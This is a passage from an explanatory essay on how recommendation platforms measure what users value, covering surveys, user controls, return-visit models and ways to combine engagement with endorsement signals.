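The measure may also partly produce the result. Someone whose ideal is to learn more about history will probably judge an hour of history videos well spent because of that ideal, whatever the hour was like. People's willingness to pay is less open to this objection. But a platform funded by advertising loses revenue when people click less, and can't collect the extra amount they would pay.

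### Surveys at the large platforms

Of seven major platforms with staff at a one-day workshop, five used surveys that asked users about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth their time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on the workshop, which had 18 participants.

Only a small fraction of users see a survey about any given post, so platforms train a model to predict how the others would have answered. One platform reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers. If the platform selects posts whose predicted answers are one standard deviation above average, the actual answers will be only about 0.2 standard deviations above average. The platform therefore loses most of the information a survey could provide when it predicts answers for people who didn't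 respond.

Even so, a weak signal can change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook included predicted answers to its "worth your time" question when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Surveys can also show when people engage with things they dislike. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking its rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content."

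Survey answers depend on the wording. Participants had often found that people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, most people give a 4 or a 5. A mildly amusing clip can also count as "worth your time" as easily as something a person would have been sorry to miss. YouTube has tried to get more varied answers with a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

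Broader questions come closer to what matters to people, but they are harder to use. Changes to ranking usually shift measures such as general well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A platform needs a very large experiment to detect such a small change, and it still won't know which posts were responsible. As a compromise, some platforms ask people about their last session when they start the next one. The student would then judge her evening after a night's sleep, but anyone who never came back wouldn't be asked.

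### Controls that few people use

People can also show what they endorse without being asked, by muting a topic, blocking an account or asking to see less of something. Unlike a rating, a setting can keep a judgement in effect after the person makes it. If the student mutes short clips at breakfast, they stay muted at midnight, when she is least likely to choose to mute them.

Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of their users touch these controls, apart from following accounts. Defaults matter a great deal. An internal Meta document quoted in a court case found that 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, but 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default. Someone who never uses a control may therefore be content with her feed, or may not have found the button.

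The controls are still useful when people use them. In 2022 Facebook trained a model to predict dislikes, using signals such as clicks on the cross in the corner of a post. Including it in the ranking raised answers to the "worth your time" question by 3.3 per cent and reduced viral inflammatory posts by 8 to 10 per cent. But people also use controls strategically, for example by reporting posts they disagree with to stop others from seeing them.

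*CTRL-Rec* (2025) proposes a way for people to control a recommender in ordinary language. The listener who wants calm music at work could then ask for it instead of refusing her favourite singer's songs until the algorithm changed. Participants in the workshop liked the general idea but doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences.

### What return visits can reveal

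A platform can record every user's return visits at no cost. It can also use them to correct mistakes that clicks encourage, if it waits long enough. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook stopped using some quality measures, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of advertisements, to rank content for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube showed fewer videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and then grown.

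Platforms typically test a change for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to adopt it, and a test that short would probably have favoured the wrong choice in both cases. These examples suggest that people eventually lose interest in some content that attracts them at first. However, the platforms also agreed that ranking by predicted engagement brings more people back than a chronological feed does, so return visits are not independent of the signals they are supposed to correct.

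People may also visit often because of a craving. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models return visits on the assumption that people generally come back more often when the content is more useful to them. Under that assumption, checking a phone every four minutes because of a craving would count as evidence that the content is very useful.

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate usefulness from impulse by looking at when people return. It uses a temporal point process, a mathematical model of events that occur at irregular times. The method assumes that impulsive enjoyment makes another visit more likely for only a short time, while useful content has a lasting effect.

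In a simplified version of such a model, the rate of return visits at time t after a visit is

rate = μ + a × e^(−t/τ₁) + b × e^(−t/τ₂)

Here μ is the person's usual rate, a is the size of the short-lived effect, b is the size of the lasting effect, and τ₁ and τ₂ determine how quickly each fades. The expected number of extra visits is a × τ₁ + b × τ₂. Suppose τ₁ is one hour and τ₂ is 14 days. A quarrel with a = 1 per hour and b = 0 brings the student back one extra time on average, as does a good cookery lesson with a = 0 and b = 1/14 per day. A monthly count of visits would not distinguish the two, but 95 per cent of the extra visits from the quarrel come within three hours, compared with less than 1 per cent of those from the lesson.

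The method could therefore distinguish a considered return from one prompted by a recent cue. It is less suited to the wanting that Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction, because sensitisation lasts for months or years. Someone who relapses three weeks after quitting would look like someone the cookery lesson had helped. Checking for notifications wouldn't rule this out, because the platform can detect only some of the cues that prompt a visit.

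### Objections to asking people

The people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Someone with a strong craving might dismiss a survey because it delays the next clip, so the platform would get the fewest answers from the people whose answers it most needs. Surveying users at random prevents the heaviest users from dominating, but it doesn't make them answer. Platforms can partly check for this bias by comparing the logs of people who do and don't answer, or by paying a small random group to reply.

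People may also answer as the person they would like to be. A man who says he wants more news about climate policy may be telling the platform what he thinks a good citizen should want, and he might be miserable with the feed he asked for. Asking him about specific posts he has just seen reduces this problem more than asking about his tastes in general. A choice that costs money is more convincing still. Participants in *Digital Addiction*, for example, gave up money to keep a tool that limited their own use.

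*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) raises a related difficulty, that people often can't explain their preferences even when they are sincere. They can tell that they prefer one plate of nachos but not how they came to prefer it. The paper therefore recommends combining stated preferences with behaviour and with evidence about people's psychological states, such as what they search for and how quickly they interact with a system. This would help with honest mistakes, but not with someone like Emily, the chemistry student whose considered judgement may itself be wrong.

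A third complaint is that designers can impose their own view of the good by choosing which questions to ask. This is a reasonable worry because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey let Facebook present its own policy as its users' preference.

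Ranking by engagement also depends on the designer's judgement, because someone has to decide that time spent watching counts and regret doesn't. A better safeguard than pointing this out is to publish the questions and the weights, and let users change how much their own answers count. What users see would then depend more on their own considered judgement and less on the designer's.

### Combining the signals

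Each signal leaves out something that another can supply. Suppose a platform knows how long people spent on four kinds of content, how they rated it at the time, and whether they said the next day that they would choose to spend the time that way again. People spent a long time on all four, so the log treats them alike:

| Example | Rated highly at the time | Would choose it again | Possible explanation |
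|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from a sister | Yes | Yes | Endorsed enjoyment |
| Funny clips that cost sleep | Yes | No | Enjoyed but disowned |
| Dull vocabulary drills | No | Yes | A considered desire to learn |
| Clips that stopped being fun | No | No | Wanting without liking, or habit |

The clips that cut into sleep get similar ratings to the sister's messages and similar next-day answers to the clips that stopped being fun. With both measures, the platform can tell a pleasure that people regret from something they neither enjoy nor approve of. A time limit might be enough for the first, while the second may not be worth recommending at all.

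The last row is still ambiguous, because a craving, a habit or a confusing chatbot could each produce it. To find out which, the platform would have to change the cue, for example by hiding thumbnails or notifications for a random group, and ask people how strongly they want to continue. Repeating the measurements on the same people over several months would show whether their wanting was growing while their liking stayed flat.

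A platform doesn't need these answers for every post. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of additional data can help it learn what kind of content it has. If 400 randomly chosen people answer a yes-or-no question about one kind of clip, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, enough to distinguish a kind that 80 per cent would choose again from one that 40 per cent would.

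How the platform combines the signals also matters. X's formula adds weighted predictions together, and Meta's training mixed hearts with helpfulness in a similar way. In a sum, high enough engagement can outweigh low endorsement. If clips score 9 for engagement and 1 for endorsement, while the sister's messages score 5 and 4, the clips rank first by 10 to 9. Han and colleagues suggest that future work could instead require a reply to meet a standard of helpfulness before its predicted hearts count. A feed could likewise require content to score at least 3 for endorsement before its engagement counts. The messages would then rank first, however high the clips scored for engagement.
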